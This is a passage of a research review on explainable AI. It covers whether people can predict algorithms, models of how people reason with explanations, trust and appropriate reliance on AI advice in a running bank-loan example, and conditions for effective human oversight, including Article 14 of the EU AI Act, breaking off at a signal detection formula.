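Each of the 1,250 participants saw a list of posts ranked by one algorithm, with some of the posts it ranked highest at the top and some it ranked lowest at the bottom. They then practised on pairs of new posts, predicting which one the algorithm would rank higher before seeing the answer. The final test used the same task without feedback. Guessing would have scored 50%.

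On average, participants were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the others. Even for the hardest algorithm that met all three, they were right 79.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the easiest of the others. The algorithms that people could predict included three that relied on large AI models to judge toxicity, factual presentation or writing quality. A simple count of first-person pronouns was much harder to predict.

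The result distinguishes being able to work through a model's calculations from understanding what its decisions are based on. Treating simulatability as a property of the model tends to conflate the two. A person can't work through a large language model's calculations by hand but may still be able to predict its judgements of writing quality. A short formula containing the supplier's "component 7" can be worked through by hand, but customers who saw only its decisions would be unlikely to guess what that input measured.

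The alignment condition doesn't make the result trivial, because even when the algorithm matched their own judgments, people still had to work out which idea it was based on, and this was the main difficulty. In the groups whose algorithm met all three conditions, 61% of participants described it correctly or nearly so, compared with less than 1% in the other groups. People who described it exactly right went on to score 97.5%. Misalignment also made the right idea harder to accept. One participant thought of news versus opinion, which was close to what the algorithm measured, but dropped the idea because the added noise kept producing results that didn't fit it.

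Some people predicted well for the wrong reasons. Eight percent of participants scored at least 80% even though their description of the algorithm matched it weakly or not at all. One put the shorter post first every time and scored 87%, although her algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. In the test for the likes algorithm, ranking by replies, retweets or views would have given the same answer for every pair. High accuracy was therefore evidence that people could predict the algorithm on those posts, but someone who ranked by replies might have failed on posts with many likes and few replies.

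Participants also tended to look for what they expected. Among people whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of engagement, 44% thought it used them. Bank customers may similarly assume, for instance, that a loan model must consider their savings.

The claim that the three conditions are always necessary and sufficient goes beyond this evidence. Popowski and colleagues tested one kind of task, chose algorithms that clearly met or failed each condition, and left out personalized feeds. Most real algorithms would be harder to classify, and the researchers accept that there is no clear point at which extra factors make an algorithm too complicated to count as compact. The bank's formula has only three familiar inputs, but a customer who sums them up as "being good with money" would still be unsure about applications near the pass mark.

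### How people use an explanation

An accuracy score shows that people made mistakes but not how they went wrong. To investigate this, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built computer models of people's reasoning. For CoAX, they asked 20 students to think aloud during prediction tasks, turned the strategies they heard into programs, and compared the programs with the answers of 335 people online. The tasks were to predict how an AI system would classify wines, forests or people's incomes from five inputs.

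One group of participants saw attributions. A second saw importance scores, which show how strongly each input supported the output but leave out anything that counted against it. A third saw no explanation.

CoAX assumes that people remember earlier cases and compare the new one with them. Older memories fade, and cases more like the new one carry more weight. To calculate the probability that a person will give a particular answer, CoAX adds up the similarities of the remembered cases that had that answer and divides by the total for all remembered cases. Suppose a loan officer remembers two refusals, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the present application, and one approval, with a similarity of 0.3. CoAX would give her a 75% probability (0.9 ÷ 1.2) of predicting a refusal. The strategies differ in what people remember and compare.

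When attributions were on the screen, everyone except those whose answers were best explained by guessing seemed to add up the contributions. This worked well, but it makes the test easier than it looks, because anyone who knows the pass mark can add −2, −24 and −6 to the average score of 28 and predict the applicant's refusal, even if the inputs have no names. When the explanation was taken away, which is a fairer test of learning, people who had practised with attributions or importance scores still predicted better than people who had never seen an explanation. However, depending on the dataset, only 32% to 65% of the attribution group still seemed to add up contributions from memory. The rest went back to relying on a few inputs that had seemed important earlier.

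Importance scores led to more varied reasoning. Between 37% and 39% of participants worked out a direction for each input and added up the scores. Between 18% and 37% looked at the most important inputs and recalled cases with similar values. Another 22% to 35% seemed to ignore the explanation, and this strategy generally worked worst.

A few people (3% to 7%) looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the applicant's details. A bank customer might notice that missed payments were the most important input in several refusals and expect a refusal whenever they are. But another applicant might have average income, average time in the job and no missed payments. Her clean record adds 6 points compared with the average customer, and the other inputs add nothing. Missed payments are again the most important input, but the bank approves her.

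CoAX's simulated people had almost the same average accuracy as the real ones, with a correlation of 0.988 across conditions. Because Bin Rawshan and colleagues had set the model's parameters to match those same people, this is weaker evidence than a match with new people would be. CoAX also fitted individual answers more closely than three standard machine-learning methods did. But on a measure that penalizes a model for having more adjustable parameters, two of those methods did better for people who saw attributions, so the evidence for CoAX's account of reasoning is weaker in that group. The researchers also inferred the strategies from people's answers, and random guessing was the best match for 14.2% of participants.

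### Rules, weights and shortcuts

The same researchers then compared two forms of explanation and added counterfactual simulation in *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026). They had 340 people predict a neural network's judgements of wines or mushrooms from six inputs. One group saw weights, like those in the bank's formula, another saw rules in the form of a small decision tree, and a third saw a mixture. Each person made 40 predictions and then tried 40 times to reverse a judgement by changing one input, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes without.

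| Task | Explanation in view? | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, mushrooms | Yes | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Predict, wine | No | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Reverse the judgement, wine | Both conditions together | 43.6% | 26.8% |

People could follow the rules while they saw them but had trouble remembering them. For mushrooms, their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% when the tree disappeared, while people who had learned weights did about as well either way. Rules worked better for the mushroom data, whose features combined in more complicated ways, and weights worked better for the wine data. A bank that uses a simple additive formula and wants customers to remember the explanation might therefore do better with weights, though it would have to test this on loans.

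The researchers' second model, CoXAM, adds a choice between strategies. It gives each strategy a value:

Value = probability of success − γ × time needed

Here γ is how much the person minds spending time. Suppose careful arithmetic gives a customer an 85% chance of a correct prediction but takes 20 seconds, while a rule of thumb gives her a 70% chance in 5 seconds. If γ is 0.005 per second, arithmetic has a value of 0.75 and the rule of thumb 0.675, so she does the arithmetic. If γ is 0.02, the values are 0.45 and 0.60, so she uses the rule of thumb. CoXAM therefore treats some mistakes as the result of a reasonable decision to save effort.

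In CoXAM's simulations, careful arithmetic did not always give more accurate answers. On the wine task, people who multiplied and added approximate numbers would be right only 48.1% of the time, no better than guessing, while those who relied on a rough sense of which inputs pushed the result up or down would be right 73.3% of the time. On the mushroom task, arithmetic did better, at 62.7% compared with 52.8% for the rough sense. The wine data contained larger numbers, which made mental arithmetic harder.

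The weakest strategy for reversing a judgement was to repeat a change from an earlier case. For example, a loan officer who once reversed a refusal by raising the income to 60 might suggest 60 to the next applicant, who needs 88. This strategy is quick, and CoXAM estimated that people who had seen rules used it in about 43% of their attempts.

Some failures may have come from inaccurate explanations rather than misunderstanding. The rules and weights only approximated the neural network, and its real boundary between two judgements often lay elsewhere. In the simulations, people who moved an input well past the boundary in the explanation succeeded more often than people who moved it just far enough. Suppose a simplified letter gave a bank's pass mark as 18 when the real mark was 20. A customer who understood the letter might propose a change that brought her to 19, and the experimenter would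 mark her wrong. Before attributing a low score to the reader, a tester should check whether the explanation was accurate for that case.

CoXAM's simulated accuracy correlated with people's accuracy at 0.91 on prediction but only 0.72 on the harder task of reversing judgements. The CoXAM and CoAX studies both excluded people who failed questions about the display and the explanations. The CoXAM study excluded 300 people and kept 340, and the CoAX study excluded 165 and kept 335. This makes sense for studying how people reason with an explanation they can read, but a bank has to write to everyone it refuses, and people who would fail such questions may need the most help.

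### Language models as test subjects

Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest using simulated people to choose hypotheses for real experiments. Other researchers ask general-purpose AI models to act as participants. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave adapted versions of five earlier human studies to 14 models that can process text and images, and checked whether the models ranked explanations in the same order as people had.

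A model can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong. Suppose customers who read letter A answer 64% of questions correctly and customers who read letter B answer 61%. If a language model scores 10 points too high on A and 12 too high on B, its scores are 74% and 73%, and A still ranks higher. If it scores 14 points too high on B, its score for B is 75% and the order reverses. The method is therefore most reliable for explanations that differ greatly in how well they work.

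Kenny and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation averaged 0.65 across all models and studies. GPT-5 mini had the highest average, 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B had the lowest, 0.31.

| What the human study measured | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Interest in seeing a recommended film | 0.76 |
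| Learning to predict new cases | 0.71 |
| Accuracy when working with AI advice | 0.67 |
| Success in improving a model | 0.57 |
| Willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal | 0.51 |

These averages overstate how well the models agree with people, because three of the studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, so a model that ranked them at random would correlate positively with the human order half the time and match it exactly one time in six. In the learning study, 13 of the 14 models had a positive correlation and eight matched the order exactly. That is well above chance, although models trained on similar data may share the same successes and errors.

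The learning study is also the only one of the five that directly tested understanding. People learned about blood alcohol with counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or neither, then predicted new cases. They scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, respectively. Kenny and colleagues treated this order as fixed when they calculated the uncertainty in their results, but the gaps are only about two points, so repeating the human study might produce a different order. They also replaced the blood-alcohol formula with invented data, since the formula was probably in the models' training data.

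Some models clearly failed to match the human order. In the study on improving a model, Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet both had a correlation of −0.5 with it. In a text-classification task, models did so well without help that an explanation had little room to improve their accuracy. A similar problem could arise with the bank's letters, because a language model can do the arithmetic in a confusing letter even when many customers can't. It might therefore rate a clear letter and a confusing one as equally good.

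Collecting more responses from a model does not solve this. Kenny and colleagues found that about 100 responses were enough to reproduce 93.4% of the pairwise comparisons in a model's full results. This shows that the model's ranking is stable, but a ranking that was consistently wrong about customers could be just as stable.

They recommend using language models alongside tests with people, and perhaps using them to choose which explanations to test. A bank with ten draft letters could have several models predict loan decisions from each, drop the drafts that led every model to predict poorly, and test the rest with customers. Paying participants need not be the main obstacle. At £7 each, the 340 people in the CoXAM study cost about £2,400, though designing a good test and recruiting people who resemble the bank's customers would cost more.

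## Effects on trust and reliance

A person may understand an explanation and still not make better decisions with it. Suppose a bank's software recommends approving or refusing each loan application and explains why, but a loan officer makes the final decision. The explanation is useful to her if it helps her follow correct recommendations and overrule incorrect ones.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

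In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as an observable act. Either can occur without the other. A customer may distrust a bank adviser but follow his advice because she has no better option, or trust him in general but reject what he says about one investment.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's actual reliability. If a user expects the system to be right 95 times out of 100 and it is right 70 times, she trusts it too much. Measuring calibration requires both the user's expectation and the system's record, so a questionnaire alone is not enough.

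Greater trust is a poor goal. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to switch to its advice when it was right, but less likely to keep their own correct judgement when it was wrong. Both relationships were weak. The paper states that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%.

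Well-calibrated trust is not enough either. Suppose the software is right 80% of the time and the officer knows this, but she can't tell which recommendations are wrong. If she overrules one in five at random, she will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if she always follows it.

Schemmer and colleagues draw a related distinction between random and systematic errors. If the software often misjudges self-employed applicants, the officer can learn to watch for those cases. If its errors have no pattern she can detect, she should always follow it if it is more accurate than she is overall, and never if it is less accurate. An explanation can improve on this only if it helps her tell good recommendations from bad ones.

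### Measuring appropriate reliance

To measure this ability, Schemmer and colleagues have people decide alone, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. Without the initial decision, an experimenter can't tell whether the advice changed someone's mind or merely agreed with it. They then calculate two ratios:

Relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases in which the person began wrong and the advice was right

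Relative self-reliance = correct decisions kept ÷ cases in which the person began right and the advice was wrong

Suppose the officer reviews one batch of applications without explanations and a similar batch with them. In each batch, she and the software initially disagree about 60 applications. The software is right about 40 of these, and she is right about the other 20.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
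|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Resists wrong advice | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Follows the software | 42 of 60 (70%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Correct final decisions | 38 of 60 | 41 of 60 |

With the explanations, she makes three more correct decisions, but she follows the software 15 percentage points more often both when it is right and when it is wrong. The explanations may simply have made her more compliant.

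Her results improved only because the software was right in most of the disagreements. If it had been right in 20 and wrong in 40, the same percentages would have given 31 correct decisions without explanations and 28 with them. A bank that tested the explanations on one group of applicants could therefore get worse results with another group.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together perform better than either would alone. The officer with explanations meets this standard, since she makes 41 correct decisions and always following the software would give 40. Yet she gives up 15 of the 20 judgements on which she was right. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness could also be judged ethically, particularly when people are responsible for overseeing high-stakes decisions. If the bank employs the officer to catch the software's mistakes,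 her resistance to wrong advice should count for more than her total number of correct decisions.

The ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, even if both are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes these ratios as one of three main approaches and finds little research on whether the approaches are valid across fields.

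### What people report about their trust

Explanations can raise people's trust ratings considerably. In the loan-approval simulation in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), average trust was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a basic one and 4.22 with an interactive one. Novices responded most strongly to explanations, which is a reason for caution because they may also be the least able to judge their quality.

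Other studies have found smaller effects or none. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers 20 papers on explainability. Several reported that explanations increased trust, especially when heatmaps helped people with complex visual tasks. Others found that explanations slowed people down, required more mental effort or failed to improve trust.

In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea to examine how explanations might lead to reliance. Each chose an AI system they had used and rated statements about it from 1 to 5. Rehman then estimated path coefficients, which show how many standard deviations one rating tends to differ by when another differs by one standard deviation.

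| Link between ratings | Path coefficient |
|---|---|
| Explainability and understanding | 0.349 |
| Transparency and understanding | 0.297 |
| Understanding and trust | 0.388 |
| Perceived accuracy and trust | 0.492 |
| Trust and self-assessed calibration | 0.631 |
| Self-assessed calibration and reliance | 0.600 |

Trust was more strongly associated with how accurate people thought the system was than with how well they felt they understood it. Multiplying the coefficients along the path from explainability through understanding, trust and calibration to reliance gives 0.349 × 0.388 × 0.631 × 0.600, or about 0.051. Even if each link were causal, making a system seem much more explainable would increase reliance only slightly through this path.

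The association between explainability and understanding also depended on how much people said they knew about AI in general. It was 0.541 for people one standard deviation above average in self-reported knowledge and 0.156 for those one standard deviation below. If people who know little about AI get less from an explanation, a bank can't assume that an explanation that works for its analysts will work for its customers.

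The survey can't establish that any of these links is causal, because Rehman measured all the variables once and didn't manipulate any of them. People may trust a system because they understand it, or feel that they understand it because they trust it. Someone who likes AI might also give high ratings on every question. Rehman considers such alternatives plausible and calls for experiments and for studies that follow people over time.

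The survey also doesn't show whether anyone's trust was well calibrated. People rated their own calibration, and Rehman did not record which systems they had in mind, so their answers can't be compared with the systems' accuracy. A loan officer who follows faulty software could sincerely report that her trust matches its performance. One of the three calibration statements, "I rely on the system appropriately", is itself about reliance, which may have inflated the link between calibration and reliance.

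Asking people how much they rely on AI is a limited substitute for observing their behavior. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so stated reliance explained about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

### Transparency and discomfort

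Transparency can also reduce trust. In *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees' Trust*, Yu and Li (2022) had 235 people with work experience read about a workplace where AI made the decisions. The AI either announced only its decision or also gave its reasons and described the process. Yu and Li found that greater perceived transparency made people see the AI as more effective, which increased their trust, but also made them more uncomfortable with it, which reduced their trust.

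The discomfort was expected, on the theory that an AI whose reasoning people can follow seems more human, so employees may fear it will replace them. The experiment varied only how much the AI disclosed, so the evidence that effectiveness and discomfort affect trust is weaker than the evidence that disclosure affects perceived transparency.

Yu and Li suggest that these opposing effects partly explain why earlier studies disagreed. Some found that transparency increased trust, others found that it made no difference, and Kizilcec's study of students found that both low and high transparency reduced trust. The theory also matters for calibration, because an employee's distrust of a system that might take her job does not reflect how often the system is wrong.

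### How explanations change decisions

Schemmer and colleagues used their two ratios in an experiment with hotel reviews, some genuine and some fake. The 199 people in the analysis each judged 16 reviews, received AI advice and could then change their answers. For about half of the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it.

The highlighted words increased switching to correct advice from 29.6% to 38.9%. Resistance to wrong advice was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average trust barely differed, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so measuring only trust would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

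This result is more encouraging than the officer's, because people used more good advice without clearly accepting more bad advice. But the evidence for the increase in switching was borderline (p = 0.05), and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Before seeing the advice, people were right about 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. The researchers also chose reviews on which the AI was right only half the time. Its normal accuracy was 86%, and at that level participants would have done much better by always following its advice.

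The type of explanation may change the balance between the two ratios. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations based on similar examples with those based on input features. People who saw examples switched to correct advice an estimated 0.3% to 32.9% more often than people who saw only features. But their resistance to wrong advice was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. Both ranges are wide, and the comparison groups differ, but the pattern resembles the loan officer's.

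A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), tested written explanations alongside AI advice based on more than one type of data. Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined its advice into one recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice down. When the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. This fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that explanations helped people spot wrong advice, and the paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that they did.

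### The 288-person loan study

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested how several kinds of AI explanation affect loan decisions. They divided 288 people, most with little lending experience, into six groups. One group had no AI help, and another saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its stated accuracy of 83%. The other four saw the same information plus similar past cases, SHAP attributions, an if-then rule or counterfactuals. Everyone practised on eight applications with feedback and then judged another eight without feedback.

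In the clearest result, the odds that people agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when it reported high confidence. Yet in the main session, only two of its four high-confidence recommendations were right, compared with three of its four low-confidence ones. Feedback on a similar mix of practice cases had not prevented people from relying more on the less accurate advice. With only eight cases, part of the effect may have come from the applications themselves, since those with high-confidence recommendations may also have looked clear to people.

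The evidence that explanations improved decisions was weaker. Cau and Spano predicted that attributions would lead to the most accurate decisions, but they found no significant advantage. They report in their abstract that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, but the p-value was 0.0149, above the threshold of 0.01 they had set to account for testing several hypotheses.

In an unplanned analysis, counterfactuals improved people's accuracy more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. People may have used them to catch some of the AI's mistakes, which is what a bank would want. However, each group had only about 48 people, who saw three wrong recommendations each, and the researchers made many comparisons, so another experiment should test this pattern before a bank relies on it.

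Participants also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than attributions. A bank that chose between them on that rating alone might reject the more useful one. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios can't be calculated for this study because participants did not make a decision before seeing the AI's advice, and those who agreed with it might have reached the same decision anyway.

### Results across many studies

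*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. People performed better with AI advice and explanations than with no support, but explanations added little to the benefit of AI advice alone. The type of explanation did not significantly affect the results.

If a bank finds that officers with explained advice do better than officers working alone, most of the improvement may come from the advice itself. To measure what the explanations add, the bank also needs a group that gets the same recommendations without explanations.

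Haag's meta-analysis also found that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so these studies may overstate how useful explanations are. A small average effect can also result from large effects in opposite directions that cancel out. For instance, explanations might help when people can inspect a photograph but do harm when they can't check a forecast. Averages of overall performance also don't show whether people became better at resisting wrong advice.

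*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. One of the studies varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct and found that explanations improved overall performance, which included both agreeing with correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. But in three of the 11, clinicians sometimes relied too much on the AI, showed automation bias or looked for confirmation of what they already believed. This was most likely when they found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time.

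### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Explanations can reassure people about wrong answers as well as right ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites research in which written explanations supporting an AI's prediction caused people to rely on it too much. People tended to believe long explanations that sounded plausible, without checking closely whether they were accurate or logically consistent.

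Rehman reports that Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people often overestimated the accuracy of AI outputs, particularly when the outputs came with explanations. The explanations could make people more confident without improving their judgement. A language model can produce a fluent argument for refusing a loan whether or not the refusal is justified, so a loan officer can't treat fluency as evidence that it is.

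A faithful explanation can also mislead a loan officer. If the credit bureau has mixed up two people's files, the software can correctly show that a missed payment took 30 points off the applicant's score, even though someone else missed the payment. An officer who was inclined to approve the loan because of the applicant's steady job might then wrongly reject it.

*Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low. This is meant to stop people from rejecting good advice without causing an equal increase in their acceptance of bad advice. But low trust may be justified. If the officer becomes suspicious because the software has made a mistake, a supporting explanation could persuade her to trust it anyway. To avoid this, the system would need some sign that its recommendation was wrong, which it could show her instead.

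### Explanations that people can check

In 2024 Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that explanations help mainly when they let people verify the AI's answer. They also concluded that explanations rarely help people and AI together perform better than either alone. On this view, even a faithful explanation of the software's reasoning may be of little use to the officer, who needs to know whether this particular recommendation is right.

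With the mixed-up credit files, an attribution for missed payments does not let the officer check whether the applicant missed one. If the software also showed the date of birth in the credit file, she could compare it with the one on the application form.

Checking also has to be quick. If verifying a recommendation took the officer as long as assessing the application herself, the software would save her no time, and she might accept the recommendation without checking it.

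The hotel-review experiment is consistent with this argument, since highlighting words did not help people resist wrong advice. Highlighting a word such as "luxury" may draw attention to a suspicious phrase, but it can't establish that the reviewer never stayed at the hotel. The experiment did not include an explanation that people could check, so it can't show that one would have worked better.

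Many decisions can be only partly checked. A loan officer can verify an applicant's income and payment history, but nobody can yet verify that she will repay a five-year loan. An explanation can expose wrong data or faulty arithmetic and still leave the prediction uncertain. To judge the prediction, the officer would learn more from the software's record on similar applicants. Rehman likewise recommends giving users accuracy rates and known failure conditions alongside explanations, and showing them cases in which the AI was wrong.

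### Does it help if the AI fits the way people think?

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* compared highlighted text, tables, flowcharts and decision trees as ways for a conversational AI to present its reasons in a medical diagnosis task. Decision trees required the least mental effort, with an average rating of 6.87 compared with 8.35 for flowcharts. The format also affected how much people trusted the AI but made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses.

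Judging by its statistics, the study had only 22 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Still, the experiment gives a hospital no evidence that choosing the format its doctors say they trust would lead to better diagnoses for patients. Easier reading may be worthwhile in itself, provided it doesn't lead doctors to check less.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists agreement with clinical reasoning, the quality of explanations, signs of the AI's confidence and feedback on its performance among the factors that influenced trust calibration. When a system combines several of these, researchers can't tell how much of the benefit came from reasoning like a doctor. Keswani and colleagues found that people preferred human-like reasoning in some high-stakes uses, but this doesn't settle the question, because people may prefer a system that they don't use well.

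A system that reasons like the officer may also share her mistakes. Shared mistakes won't appear in either reliance ratio, because she and the system never disagreed. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Tests of human-like systems should therefore also report how often the person and the system were both wrong.

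*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* examines how people choose between AI advisers that match their decisions and values in different ways. It focuses on personal and moral advice, where there may be no objectively correct answer. Without one, researchers can't calculate the two reliance ratios. If two advisers both tell someone to lend money to her brother, one because family loyalty matters and the other because the loan will earn interest, she may reasonably prefer the one that shares her values. Her choice shows which adviser suits her, but not whether she can recognize bad advice.

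### The missing test of traceability

The experiments say much less about the records behind a decision than about reasons and their presentation.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Closest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Highlighted words or no explanation | Transparency |
| *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* | Features, examples, both or no explanation | Transparency |
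| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Written explanations; combined or separate advice | Transparency |
| Yu and Li | Decision alone, or with reasons and process | Transparency |
| Cau and Spano | No AI, AI advice alone, or advice with one of four explanations | Transparency and cognitive alignment |
| *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* | Format of the explanation; reliability of the AI | Cognitive alignment |

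Rehman's survey measured perceptions of transparency and explainability without varying either. None of the comparisons in the table tests whether people make better decisions when they can inspect a trace, or whether they decide more carefully when they must justify their decisions to someone. Schemmer et al. and Cau and Spano paid participants a bonus for correct answers, but that is different from having to defend a refusal to an auditor.

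The closest study is *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which measured how often people used the AI's explanations and the underlying evidence in their decisions. People who used the explanations more tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the evidence more tended to report relying on it less. This correlation doesn't show whether looking at evidence makes people more sceptical or sceptical people are more inclined to look at it. Evidence for an answer is also only one part of a full trace.

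A bank could run the missing experiment with old applications whose correct decisions it knows. It would plant errors, such as mixed-up credit files, in some applications. One group of officers would get the usual explanation, and another would get that explanation plus the source records. Suppose 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations in the officer's batch came from mixed-up files. If the records helped her catch nine of these, and she resisted two of the other eight, she would resist 11 of 20 instead of five. If she still switched to correct advice in 36 of 40 cases, she would make 47 correct decisions instead of 41.

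The bank would also have to measure how long the officer took and how many records she opened. An officer who checks every file during a two-hour experiment may stop doing so when she has 60 applications to finish that day.

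## What human oversight needs

Human oversight means that people watch a system with the ability and authority to correct or stop it, and an explanation provides only part of that. A loan officer who must finish 60 applications in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. Even if her screen shows a faithful explanation in words she understands, with the full trace one click away, she may be too rushed to compare two dates of birth. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, class explainable AI as a supporting layer, which can make a system easier to interpret or audit without giving anyone meaningful control over it.

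### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means the human overseer can make a relevant difference. An officer who can press "object" has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option if nobody reads the objections. Liu and Xu give the example of a doctor who disputes an AI diagnosis. The system must let her change the result, and the hospital must then use the changed version.

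Epistemic access means the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what would happen if she stepped in. Self-control means she can choose an action and carry it out, which she may be unable to do if she is exhausted or so bored that her mind wanders. Fitting intentions means she wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of university admissions who meets the other three conditions but uses his power to mark down applicants of colour.

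| Condition | Transparency can add | Accountability can add | Cognitive alignment can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Nothing directly | A record of who may change a decision | Nothing directly |
| Epistemic access | The factors behind a recommendation | The source data and past errors | Reasons that she can take in quickly |
| Self-control | Nothing directly | A reason to stay attentive | Less mental effort |
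| Fitting intentions | Nothing directly | A duty to justify her own decisions | Nothing directly |

Explainability therefore helps mostly with epistemic access. The bank has to supply authority, time and incentives separately. Even if a log lists the officer who may reverse a refusal, the bank still has to give her the power to do it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that people generally can't absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high, so a better explanation may be useless to an officer who has no time to read it.

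Accountability comes closest to supplying an incentive, but it can also discourage officers from correcting the software. An officer who must write a report whenever she overrules it, and who doubts that she could defend her reasons, may let a decision stand that she believes is wrong. Sterz and colleagues warn of this effect. The bank could reduce it by also asking her to justify a random selection of the recommendations she accepts. Sterz and colleagues also warn about conflicting roles. For example, an officer with a monthly lending target has a reason not to examine approvals too closely.

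The first three conditions are also their conditions for moral responsibility. On this account, an officer without the time or power to stop a wrong refusal isn't morally responsible for it, even if the bank's log names her as responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) found in an experiment on overseeing a drone that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than participants who had a choice. These are feelings about responsibility, so the result doesn't show who would have been better at preventing the crash.

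*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into work design, argues that motivating and satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have fitting intentions, although designers can't rule out an overseer who means harm.

The four conditions are more useful for predicting why oversight will fail than for showing that it works, because Sterz and colleagues count an overseer's knowledge as sufficient if it lets her achieve her objectives. The bank therefore has to see how many mistakes an officer catches to find out whether she knows enough.

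### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
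- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes automation bias as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Sterz and colleagues find the reference out of place because it singles out one psychological effect when others, such as exhaustion, matter too. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, because it focuses on providers, doesn't adequately address system design and context of use as causes of the bias. The paper also discusses how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. An officer who has passed a test on automation bias could still accept every recommendation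 because she is behind schedule.

The five abilities cover much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by epistemic access, causal power and self-control, but barely cover intentions. Article 26 separately requires the organization using a system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Explanations can't supply that authority. Neither list includes time, though a court might count it as support.

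Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. An officer could interpret a score of −4 correctly and still not notice that the credit file belongs to another woman.

Cuatrecasas lists the part of the Act containing Article 14 as postponed, so the article, like the logging duties, will apply to credit assessment from December 2027. Technical standards should make it more specific by then, but following them creates only a presumption that a system complies. Courts will still have to decide what counts as effective oversight.

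### Oversight as error detection

One way to measure effectiveness is to test how well the officer detects errors. Suppose the bank's software makes 1,000 loan decisions, 50 of them wrong, and she reviews all 1,000. Her hit rate, H, is the share of wrong decisions that she flags. Her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct decisions that she flags.

Signal detection theory uses these rates to separate her ability to tell wrong decisions from correct ones from her willingness to object. It assumes that each case arouses some degree of suspicion and that she objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. For correct decisions, the degrees of suspicion form a bell curve. For wrong decisions, they form another of the same width but with a higher average. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

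d′ = z(H) − z(F)

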